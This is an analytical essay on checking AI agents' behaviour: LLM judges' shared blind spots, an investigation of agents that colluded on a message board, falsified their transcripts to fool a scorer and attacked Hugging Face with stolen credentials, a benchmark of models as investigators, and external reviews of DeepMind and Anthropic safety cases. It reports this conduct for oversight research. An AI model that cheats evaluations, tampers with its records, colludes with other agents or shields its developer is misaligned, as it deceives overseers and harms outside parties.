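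The judge's ability sets another limit. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no such correction can save more than half the human labels. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 matched human preferences between chatbot answers in only 68% of about 55,000 comparisons. The paper proposes training a classifier to predict where the model and people will agree, and using the model's labels only in those cases.

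UK AISI's framework for assessing LLM judges helps explain why a judge and a person disagree. In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) fit a regression that predicts each grade from several factors, such as who gave it, which model wrote the answer, which question it answered and how long it was. The regression gives a range of plausible sizes for each factor's effect. An evaluator can therefore use the same data to estimate which of two models is better and how biased the judge is.

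In one example, which uses simulated data like all the others, agreement between people and LLM judges is worse than chance. In the regression, the judges consistently give lower scores than people do. Agreement rises substantially once that shift is removed, so most of the disagreement was bias rather than noise. An evaluator can subtract a constant bias, but reducing noise takes a better judge or more data. The framework can also test whether a judge favours answers from its own model family. However, it needs enough disagreements to work, and with ten misses in 100,000 transcripts there would be almost none.

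### The precedent in legal document review

Lawyers have dealt with similar problems for decades. In US civil cases, each side must hand over the documents that the other side properly requests, and there may be millions to search. The rules require a reasonable inquiry at a proportionate cost, but they also treat an incomplete answer as a failure to answer.

Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, gathered the evidence on how well people find relevant documents. In a 1985 study by Blair and Maron, skilled paralegals ran keyword searches until they believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents. On average they had found 20%. Because 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, they had no sign of how many they had missed.

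Reading every document does not solve the problem of measuring errors, because careful readers disagree about what is relevant. In a study by Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, two teams of professional reviewers read the same 5,000 documents. Of the documents that at least one team marked as relevant, both teams marked only 28%. A senior lawyer then settled the disagreements, and measured against the resulting labels, the teams' recall was 77% and 84%. Measured against the documents that the company had originally handed over to the government, recall for the same work was 49% and 53%.

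In technology-assisted review, people label a small number of documents and software uses the labels to sort the rest. In a 2008 exercise run by the US standards agency NIST, the firm H5 examined 7,992 documents out of 6.9 million and achieved 62% recall with 81% precision. Grossman and Cormack analysed the 2009 exercise and concluded that two assisted teams had done better than the official assessors would have done by reading everything. Cormack's university fielded one of the two teams, which is a reason for some caution. The comparison also involved law students and contract lawyers rather than specialists in the case.

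US courts came to accept the method partly because the alternative was so imperfect. Judge Andrew Peck approved it in 2012 in *Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a New York case. Grossman and Cormack's *Selected Court Citations* quotes him as writing that the goal is higher recall and precision than another review method would give, at a cost proportionate to the value of the case. This standard compares methods and does not require perfection.

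Peck wrote in his opinion that the defendant's transparency also made approval easier. The defendant had agreed to show the plaintiffs the documents it used to train the software, including those it had marked irrelevant, unless they were legally privileged. An opposing party wants to find gaps, often knows what kinds of document ought to exist, and can ask a judge to order another search. Blair and Maron's paralegals had none of this pressure and overestimated their recall almost fourfold. A developer that scans its own transcripts is closer to the paralegals' position, since nobody with an opposing interest normally sees the unflagged ones.

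### Shared blind spots

All these methods treat human labels as the truth, but human reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose people labelled every transcript in the running example and found 70 of the 100 problems. The 30 they missed could plausibly include the ten that the scanner missed, since a subtle problem is likely to be hard for both. The scanner would then appear to have perfect recall, because it flagged all 70 problems that people found, and the 20 real problems that only the scanner found would count as false alarms.

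A scanner may also share blind spots with the model it reviews. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. When a model graded others against its own answers, it overrated weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. In transcript review, a scanner that judges it acceptable for an agent to use a password it found will not flag the agent for doing so.

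Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. The AI judges they tested gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after accounting for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model was clearly more accurate on a multiple-choice test.

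Using several judges helps less than it seems to. Kohli asked nine models from seven families to classify how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people on each pair. The nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent judges would almost never have been wrong together. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so the figure may be lower than it would be for clearer questions.

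*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each chose the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Under the formula for repeated runs of a task, the three count as about 1.4 independent judges. On pairs from a safety dataset, their average accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

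In the running example, a second scanner that also had 90% recall would find nine of the ten problems the first one missed if their misses were independent. With the same correlation of 0.56 between their misses, it would find only about four.

Switching to a different type of judge may not avoid the first judge's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLMs with specialised grading models and found that the LLMs repeated nearly all of one such model's confident errors. The study could not determine how much of this overlap came from shared training, overly literal reading, unstated conventions or disagreement among the human raters. When two very different judges reject the same human label, sometimes the label needs checking.

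Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes judges share. They found that weaker, open-weight models made errors largely unrelated to those of the strongest models. Adding five of these weaker models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges on one benchmark, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

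## When AI agents carry out the investigation

In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers reviewed an incident in which AI agents had attacked another company. They had far more transcripts than they could read, so AI agents did most of the reading and wrote most of the analysis. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned and is unusually frank about the analysis agents' mistakes.

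The incident began on 7 July, when OpenAI started running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 found a place inside OpenAI's systems where they could leave messages for one another. They worked together on ways to fool the program that scored the benchmark. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly hoping to learn how the scoring worked. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, concluded the next day that it was probably connected with the attack, and told the public on 21 July. About 95% of the agents ran on a research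 model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

### The size of the task

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, joined Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR as a contractor. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, trying to answer seven agreed questions, including what the agents had done, why, and whether they had tried to hide it. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. OpenAI also gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, and they used about $400,000 worth.

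Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, but OpenAI did not let the investigators publish exact figures. If they averaged 2 million tokens, the set contained 2.6 billion tokens, or about 1.95 billion words. Reading that at 250 words a minute would take 130,000 hours, or about 72 person-years. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) equates the transcripts with roughly 10,000 typical novels, which would take 33 person-years to read at 90,000 words a novel, so the assumed average may be about double the true one. It could also be too low. If the average was 5 million tokens, reading the set would take about 180 person-years.

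The difference between the figures matters little for this investigation. A transcript of 2 million tokens takes 100 hours to read. Three people working ten hours a day for six days have 180 hours between them, enough to read fewer than two of the 1,300 transcripts.

Volume was much less of a problem for the model. OpenAI let the investigators process up to 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit and up to 400 million on the third. At the higher rate, the model could in principle process the whole set of transcripts in under seven minutes. The $400,000 works out to about $3 for each of the 130,000 hours of reading, although it paid for many passes over the same transcripts and for some analysis that nobody had time to read.

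### How the agents did the reading

For part of the work, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol scan every transcript twelve times, each time for a single defined kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to warn a human. The model read one context window at a time, which is the amount of text it can take in at once. For each window, it listed the most relevant entries, explained what was happening in them and rated their importance from 1 to 5.

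An analysis agent, also running on GPT-5.6 Sol, then received the results of each sweep. It read the highest-rated examples and a random selection of the others, and looked up some of the transcripts they came from. Sometimes it told a sub-agent to read a whole transcript and answer questions about it. It wrote one or more documents that described how common the behaviour was and included the most striking cases. For other questions, analysis agents often managed large trees of sub-agents and decided for themselves how to proceed.

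People read many of the messages on the board directly, along with selected passages from many transcripts, usually ones an analysis agent had found. They also read some passages chosen at random and some that OpenAI's researchers recommended. These were a small part of the whole, but they were the only transcript passages people read that did not depend on an analysis agent's judgement of what was interesting.

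Some of the agents' work was easy to check. The transcripts did not record when each action took place, so an analysis agent wrote a script that found moments when an agent had seen the real time and estimated the times in between. The investigators tested the script by hiding known times and comparing them with the estimates. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. Stretches with many known times were over-represented in the tests, and the worst error was about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates for those were within a few minutes.

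Questions about motive were much harder to check. Analysis agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when recruitment peaked, and tagged each with the reasons it had expressed. They found an interest in the scoring program in 97, and an interest in finding solutions or other agents' records in 89. The investigators did not have time to inspect these tags closely. It is still plausible that the attack was mainly about the scoring program, because the agents had worked out how to generate correct answers within hours of setting up the message board, and so had little reason to steal them.

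The analysis agents shortened the transcripts roughly 4,000-fold, but they still produced well over a thousand pages, and the bottleneck moved from reading the transcripts to checking the AI-written analysis. At 500 words a page, a thousand pages would take about 33 hours to read. The documents were often hard to understand and often did not highlight the most important findings. To confirm a claim, a person had to go back to messages and scraps of reasoning that made little sense without a lot of surrounding context. The investigators had time to use only a little of the output from the sweeps on joint projects and on team structure, and from the final sweep on evading security checks.

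### How the data grew

The investigators planned a single two-day visit. They went back twice, mainly because they could not tell how much of the relevant data they had.

| Visit | Transcripts | Share of message-board activity they covered |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Unknown at the time |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% |

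OpenAI had assembled the first transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, so the sample probably over-represented the attack and under-represented the agents' other projects. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and the full contents of the message board, which arrived late on the last day. They wrote in their draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

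On the second visit, the investigators measured how much of the activity their transcripts covered. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and told an analysis agent to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the analysis agent found transcripts for three. OpenAI then searched more thoroughly and found six. In a larger check, OpenAI traced 25% of about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack to the investigators' transcripts. Allowing for some missed matches, the 285 transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

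Those figures also provide a small test of the analysis agent. At least six of the fifteen messages had an author in the data, and the agent found the author of only three. Six cases are too few to estimate reliably how often the agent misses a match, but they show that "no match found" was weak evidence that no match existed.

For the third visit, OpenAI supplied every transcript from the relevant week that came from one of the two models and contained the board's address, which added more than a thousand transcripts. The investigators repeated the test with a new random sample of 100 messages. An analysis agent traced 93 to the exact action that posted them, found the likely author of six more, and failed on one. One failure in 100 puts the 95% upper bound on the share of messages written by agents missing from the data at just under 5%, which is consistent with the investigators' belief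 that the agents in their data wrote well over 95% of the messages. Many transcripts had short gaps or ended early, so the data covered only a little over 90% of what those agents did.

The extra data changed the team's understanding of what had happened. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote afterwards that the team did not learn about the altered records, the agent that coordinated much of the cheating, or the overall structure of the projects until the third visit, and did not properly understand many of these things until its last day. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview about the investigation, Cotra explained that the team already knew the agents had names and told each other to hold or go ahead, but could not tell whether this was real coordination or a kind of play-acting.

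If the investigators had stopped after the second visit, their report would have left out most of what they now consider central. Reading the 285 transcripts more carefully might not have helped much, because about 70% of the activity was outside them. Tracing a random sample of 100 messages showed that the transcripts were missing this activity, and a person could read all 100 messages in minutes.

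### Altered records

Some agents had altered their own records to get past an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained their answers. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts (about 7%) contain false entries. The false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents discussed them openly in their written reasoning.

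The first sweep for deception missed these entries. The investigators found examples in follow-up work and added a sweep for tampering on the third visit. That sweep also missed some entries, including one by the agent that had started the message board, so the true number is probably higher. The estimated share of agents interested in tampering was at least 20% under a strict definition and about 50% under earlier, looser ones.

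Large, successful alterations might leave no evidence. Wijk and colleagues argue that such alterations are unlikely, because they would expect to also see attempts that were more sophisticated than the crude tests they found but short of a perfect cover-up. The argument is reasonable, but the search for those attempts relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already missed simpler ones. The message board may also have been altered. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after other agents had gained administrator access to the systems that hosted it. The investigators found only failed attempts to delete or edit messages, but they cannot rule out successful ones.

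The late discovery supports the writer Robin Sloan's argument in *Slop-vestigation and the digital pantograph* (2026) that a language model asked to read documents and answer questions will return answers, while a person who reads them also comes away with new questions. Nobody could run a sweep for altered records until somebody had thought to look for them. Analysis agents can look for surprises too, and the investigators told one to search all the transcripts for anything interesting. It found some real examples of conflict between agents, but many of its claims did not hold up when checked.

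### Errors in the analysis

Wijk and colleagues list several errors that they did not catch for some time. One analysis agent left a large amount of the data out of an early chart. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts and reported them. Both mistakes would have been hard to see in the finished product, because a chart with missing data looks like any other chart and an invented difference is convincing to a reader who has not seen both sets.

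Other errors came from the standard methods that the agents used. The sweep for agents that considered warning a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. The false alarms did little harm, but the claim that almost no agent thought of warning anyone also depends on how many real cases the sweep missed. Elsewhere in the analysis, a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted messages by project. It was so bad at distinguishing two kinds of cheating that the investigators merged the categories. They did this work at the last minute and did not check exactly what information Terra had received about each message.

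The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, with an innocent-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the case. It suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the attacker had approval from the message board, which was made up of other agents taking part in the attack.

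This kind of error is more worrying than a miscount because it biases many summaries in the same direction. The investigators suspect that their account may be too charitable about the agents' reasoning and deception, and may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. A second opinion from the same model made the account even more charitable, as one would expect when the reviewer and checker share blind spots.

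The investigators had no protection against an analysis agent that deliberately misled them. GPT-5.6 Sol was reviewing its own conduct, since it had taken part in the attack and 122 of the transcripts in the final batch came from copies of it. In that incident it had worked with other agents on things it knew were not allowed, and reading the transcripts could have made cooperation with other agents seem more relevant to it. The investigators saw no sign of lying but are not confident that they would have noticed it. Cotra said in the interview that the method was "completely not robust" to this possibility.

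The published accounts also differ on at least one detail. According to Wijk and colleagues, an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and posted them to the board. OpenAI reported that an agent found 14 that day and posted them there. Both may be right if they counted different things, but readers cannot determine this without access to the transcripts.

### The investigators' verdict

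Wijk and colleagues conclude that, without AI, a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time they had. They say that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors and written more useful and better calibrated reports. As a result, they are less confident in their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

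Wijk and colleagues' findings vary in certainty because they rest on different methods. The number of agents on the message board, about 1,200, comes from a plain text search that anyone with the data could repeat. The number that joined the attack, about 700, comes from an LLM sweep, so it depends on how the model interpreted "attack". Claims about motives depend on a model's reading of other models' reasoning. The weakest findings are that something was absent or rare, such as attempts to deceive humans, because readers cannot see which cases the analysis missed. The researchers say their scans cannot rule out much stronger examples, especially if there were only a few.

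Greenblatt half-jokingly called the effort a "slop-vestigation", after the slang word for low-quality AI output. The analysis agents were about as capable as the agents they were investigating, but the incident was still not easy to understand, partly because an agent can read only a limited amount. If the data contained 2.6 billion tokens, an agent that could hold a million at once would see less than 0.04% of it. It would have to rely on its sub-agents' summaries, as the investigators relied on the summaries it gave them.

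Greenblatt expects the problem to get worse because agents' ability to pursue large, misaligned goals seems to be growing faster than people's ability to understand what the agents are doing. This judgement is based largely on one incident, but several conditions that helped the investigation may not last. The agents reasoned in ordinary language, they were not much more capable than people in general, and the investigators had no strong reason to expect sabotage from the model they used. Future incidents may also be much larger.

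### Testing agents as investigators

Other researchers soon turned a similar incident into a test. Simon Willison describes how agents discovered they could edit public wikis and spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages to collaborate on a benchmark. The people who uncovered this published a report and its data. In September 2026, *How good are slop-vestigators?* introduced MessageBoardAuditBench, which measures how much of that human report a model can recover from the raw logs.

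The benchmark's developers extracted 40 findings from the human report and dropped two that the logs could not support. They removed the original team's annotations from the data and gave it to twelve models with a short instruction to work out what had happened and why. Each model wrote reports of 2,500 to 3,000 words under time limits of 10 minutes, 30 minutes and two hours, with three attempts at each limit. The models could not search the web or use sub-agents, so the setup was simpler than the one at OpenAI.

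Coverage of the 38 findings makes up 70% of the score, and how well the opening summary conveys the main story makes up the other 30%. A language model, Claude Fable 5.1, graded both. It scored each finding from 0 to 1, and the developers then rescaled these scores so that anything up to 0.5 counted as zero.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, 51.5%, and the best single run reached 56.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that the investigators had used at OpenAI, scored 48.6%. The developers say in their summary that top models cover up to 51% of the findings, but 51.5% is the combined score. If Opus 5's summaries had earned 80%, for example, its coverage of the findings would have been about 39%. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, also contributed to Opus 5's result, because it took over when Opus 5 declined to continue in all three two-hour runs.

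More time helped some models a lot. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29% with 10 minutes, 38.8% with 30 minutes and 48.6% with two hours, gaining about ten points each time the time limit tripled or quadrupled. An eight-hour run would score about 58% if that pattern held, but it may not, since GPT-6 Astra and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 did worse with two hours than with 30 minutes.

Astra averaged only 38.4%, although it is newer and generally stronger than Sol. The developers suggest this is partly because it prioritised poorly. When they asked for a longer report of 5,000 words, Astra's coverage rose by six percentage points, twice the next largest gain, so it had apparently found things that it left out of the shorter version. This matches the complaint from the OpenAI investigation that analysis agents often failed to highlight what mattered most. However, the length limit may have been too strict. The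 developers later explained that they had based it on an agent's count of the words of prose in the human report, and that the agent had stopped counting partway through.

The grader is another weak point. The developers scored one report by hand, and Fable 5.1 came within 0.1 of their scores in 26 of 30 cases. They later added that they had seen Fable's scores and adjusted their own where they disagreed. Given automation bias, the true agreement rate is probably lower. Even without that bias, the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 95%. Their check of the summary grades was better because they graded 36 summaries before seeing Fable's grades. When they clearly preferred one summary to another, Fable agreed 91% of the time.

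The scoring also doesn't penalize invented claims, a kind of error that caused trouble at OpenAI. A model earns coverage points for each human finding it recovers, so it could do well on the benchmark and still produce reports that people would have to check line by line. It gets no credit for a true finding that the human team missed.

### Would agents investigate their own developer fairly?

The developers noticed that OpenAI's models often recognised a swarm of agents in the logs but were less likely than other models to suggest that an AI company was running it internally. To test whether the models were protecting OpenAI, the developers changed the names and network addresses in the data to make the agents look like Anthropic's. The OpenAI models were also reluctant to blame Anthropic. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 15% of the relevant findings in the original version and 24% in the altered one,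 which is consistent with self-protection, but the models' differences between the two versions were not statistically significant.

The developers estimated a roughly 5% chance that the models were covering up for other AIs. One reader wondered whether Astra might recognise its own writing style despite the changed names. The developers thought such selective sabotage was unlikely but worth following up. The experiment had only six findings and a few runs per model, so it could not have ruled out a small bias.

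An obvious safeguard, suggested by another reader, is to give the logs to a different company's model. One practical obstacle is that the model may refuse the task. In the benchmark, Anthropic's models sometimes refused, and Fable 5.1 refused every time, so the benchmark's developers excluded it from the results. At OpenAI, safeguards against hacking also hindered investigators until the company let them use GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters. A different company's model would have less reason to protect the developer's own model, but the two would still share some errors.

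### Reconstruction and investigation

One reader objected that the benchmark tests reconstruction rather than investigation. At OpenAI, much of the difficulty was in noticing that the data were incomplete, asking for more, deciding which records to trust and revising the account as new evidence arrived. The benchmark gives each model a fixed set of logs and rewards it for matching a finished report, so a model would not be penalized for never questioning its data.

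The developers accepted that the benchmark does not cover all of these skills. They guessed that models' performance varies widely across them and, from experience with coding agents, that models are not very good at asking for more information. This makes the objection more serious, because the investigation at OpenAI improved most when the team obtained more data. The benchmark scores therefore probably overstate how well an agent would do without people directing it.

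Another reader asked how models would do on narrower questions, such as whether a given claim about the logs is true. The developers expected models to do quite well, but had chosen the open-ended version because deciding which findings are worth reporting is an important part of a real investigation. They also guessed that agents are already fairly good at collecting evidence once they understand the overall picture. If so, human investigators should spend their limited time working out that picture, deciding what to look for and testing whether the data are complete. They would still have to check the evidence the agents collect, but narrow questions would make that easier.

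## Reviewing the safety argument itself

Suppose people had read all of the hypothetical developer's 100,000 transcripts correctly and found no agent using a password without permission. The developer then writes a safety case whose main claim is that the agent will not misuse passwords. Reviewers cannot tell whether this case is sound by reading more transcripts. They have to ask what counts as misuse, whether the claim covers an agent that runs the payroll, and why good behaviour in a test would predict good behaviour in that job. They may also notice that no test put a password within the agent's reach. No transcript records this gap, so reviewers can find it only by working out which tests should exist and checking whether they do.

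Safety engineers use the word "defeater" for a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine a step in the argument. Much of reviewing a safety case is finding defeaters and checking whether the developer has answered them.

### The review of DeepMind's case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, describes such a review step by step. The six reviewers used Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield, a co-author of the review, developed with John Rushby for other safety-critical industries. The method breaks a case into claims, the evidence for them, and the arguments that connect the two. The goal is a case with no remaining credible doubt that could change the conclusion.

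DeepMind's argument has two premises: severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them. If both premises are true, the conclusion follows, so the reviewers had to establish what the premises meant and whether the evidence supported them.

Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down every doubt, to avoid influencing one another. They raised early versions of many of the objections they later developed in detail, and could already tell that the case was incomplete. Reviewers with more experience of AI, model testing and safety engineering found more at this stage. A reviewer with a week instead of three months would probably do best to keep this step and drop some of the others.

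The reviewers then looked at the scope of the main claim, that model X in deployment Y could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned. In the rest of its paper, DeepMind argues for a narrower claim, that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind did not define severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold: a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills 100 to 1,000 people or causes thousands of casualties. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android and Search.

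They also asked how long the case would stay valid. DeepMind extends it to immediate successors of the model within four months, but names no measurable sign that would show it has lapsed. The case depends on the model having limited ability to plan and to understand its surroundings, and the company is trying to improve both abilities in its models because customers want them.

DeepMind had not published a description of the whole system, so the reviewers drew a diagram of it. The diagram has eleven parts, including the agent's tools, memory and permissions, the monitors and logs, and the people who can approve or stop an action. DeepMind's tests covered only the language model.

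The reviewers then thought of routes to severe harm and compared them with DeepMind's. They worked out four in detail, some of which required neither stealth nor situational awareness. In one scenario, a safety researcher tests an agent using an account with too many privileges and an open internet connection. The agent collects credentials and establishes itself outside the company. Three months after the review, agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face in an incident that also began in a test environment.

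Two reviewers then checked the logic. Each examined every element of one branch of the argument and criticised the other's work. Their final list has 20 defeaters. DeepMind had already named ten of them in its own paper, including that a model might act too fast for people to oversee and that the paper's comparisons with human performance rested on very few people. DeepMind was honest to name these doubts, but it did not estimate how much risk each one leaves or explain why that risk is acceptable.

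One new defeater concerns the "at least one" in DeepMind's second premise. Showing that a model lacks one ability is enough only if harm requires both, and the reviewers argue that the model's surroundings can supply what it lacks. A prompt may contain information the model would otherwise have to work out. A series of steps that each look harmless may escape notice even if the model has no skill at hiding them. The reviewers recommend that DeepMind show that the model lacks both abilities.

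The first premise depends on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind's diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence for this claim. The reviewers searched the paper and found neither, only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees.

The reviewers also looked for counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and one estimate put the losses in the UK alone at $2 billion or more. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary controls let a single harmful change through without anyone needing to hide it. CrowdStrike is the stronger counterexample, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers'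 threshold for severe harm.

### Weighing the tests and arguing the other side

Two of the reviewers weighed DeepMind's evidence using confirmation theory. For each claim, they asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, and rated the answer on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They avoided numbers because the probabilities would have been subjective and the tests overlapped. The results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on DeepMind's stealth tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in real use. The ratings for situational awareness followed the same pattern.

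The reviewers found this step the least useful. They thought it made them look at the evidence from several angles, but its outputs were "not directly useful", and they suggest doing it only if time permits. The close reading behind the ratings still helped, because it showed that nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness checked whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file to finish its task. The reviewers count the eleven as about three distinct tests, much as ten runs of one task provide less evidence than ten different tasks.

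Finally, the reviewers wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. One concerns behavioural tests. Engineers of systems that could cause severe harm often have to show failure rates of around one in a billion. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take about three billion trials without a failure. DeepMind also could not rule out that the model had deliberately underperformed.

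Another counter-case is about human oversight. AI systems can produce more output than people can review, and reviewers are subject to automation bias, alert fatigue and time pressure. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time. The last counter-case is that industries such as aviation and nuclear power also require evidence about the organisation, for instance how it controls changes to a product after testing.

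The six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is 600 hours, enough for one person to read 1,200 of the invented transcripts. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind beyond a clarification at the start and comments on a draft near the end, and they spent part of their time reconstructing documents that the company might already have. They say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material first.

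The reviewers judged the safety case as if it supported a decision to deploy the model, although it may have been a research exercise. Some of their criticisms concern the rules of the format they chose, such as the one discouraging "either/or" arguments. These matter less than the undefined terms and missing evidence, which would be problems in any format.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

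METR reviewed three arguments by Anthropic over seven months, and its reviewers could ask the company questions. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, covered Claude Opus 4.6. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, covered whether the same model could automate research.

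| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review period | 20 August to 26 October, nearly ten weeks | 11 February to 4 March, three weeks | 6 March to 27 April, over seven weeks |
| People | "A small team" | "A small team"; five named authors | "A small team" |
| Private material | Unredacted report, internal review, sample test data, answers to a checklist, one staff interview | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Internal review, some monitoring results, survey questions and details of follow-up |
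| Main dispute | Whether the model could hide bad goals without reasoning about them in writing | Whether the alignment tests would catch hidden misbehaviour, and how capable the model was | Whether a staff survey could rule out dangerous abilities |
| Effect of revisions | From 17 minor and 6 significant issues to 9 and 3 | 6 minor and 2 significant issues removed | 1 minor and 1 significant issue removed, in anticipation of edits |

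The periods include time spent waiting for replies, so they are a poor guide to effort. If the March review's five authors had all worked on it full time for three weeks, it would have taken about three and a half person-months, slightly less than the DeepMind review.

In the 2025 review, METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's judgement depended on. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions, since a model trained that way might learn to leave them out. Anthropic first answered that the amount of such training had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An outsider who had only the published report and raised the same doubt could not have made Anthropic check.

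METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to see whether their accounts matched. It managed to interview only one before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistency. One interview is limited verification, and METR also could not check Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind its models.

The main dispute in that review was about written reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR largely agreed, but thought that deciding to conceal a goal, or recognising a test, might be simple enough to need no written reasoning. The alignment tests would then be weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed. METR still agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low, largely because Opus 4 was not very capable. According to Bowman and colleagues, drafting the report and working with its reviewers led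 Anthropic to revise its threat models substantially, and supported changes to training meant to make the model's reasoning easier to monitor.

By March 2026 METR was less comfortable. One of Anthropic's four main claims was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests, and METR rated its agreement with that claim as "uncertain". METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not used the same setup or detection method for both. Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour, and METR reasoned that it might have missed other kinds too.

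Anthropic's private answers settled some of the disputes. METR dropped one objection after Anthropic explained why the new model refused fewer requests for help with safety research, but readers of the published report did not get that explanation. In another answer, Anthropic said that its experiments on secret side tasks had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught errors elsewhere in the report.

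Revisions make a report more accurate, but they also hide how the developer argued before anyone objected. METR therefore advises readers of the March and May reviews to start with the version of each that covers the report as originally received.

### A survey of sixteen people

The May review shows how much a single number can hide. Opus 4.6 had outgrown most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous research ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none of them believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

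The original answers were less reassuring, because three people had said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five, and in March METR's reviewers understood that all five had then changed their answers. For the May review, they received the survey questions and more detail about the follow-up, and learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The correct result was that, after the follow-up, fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one had not answered. Repeated questioning about one sentence had uncovered the mistake, which METR had repeated in March.

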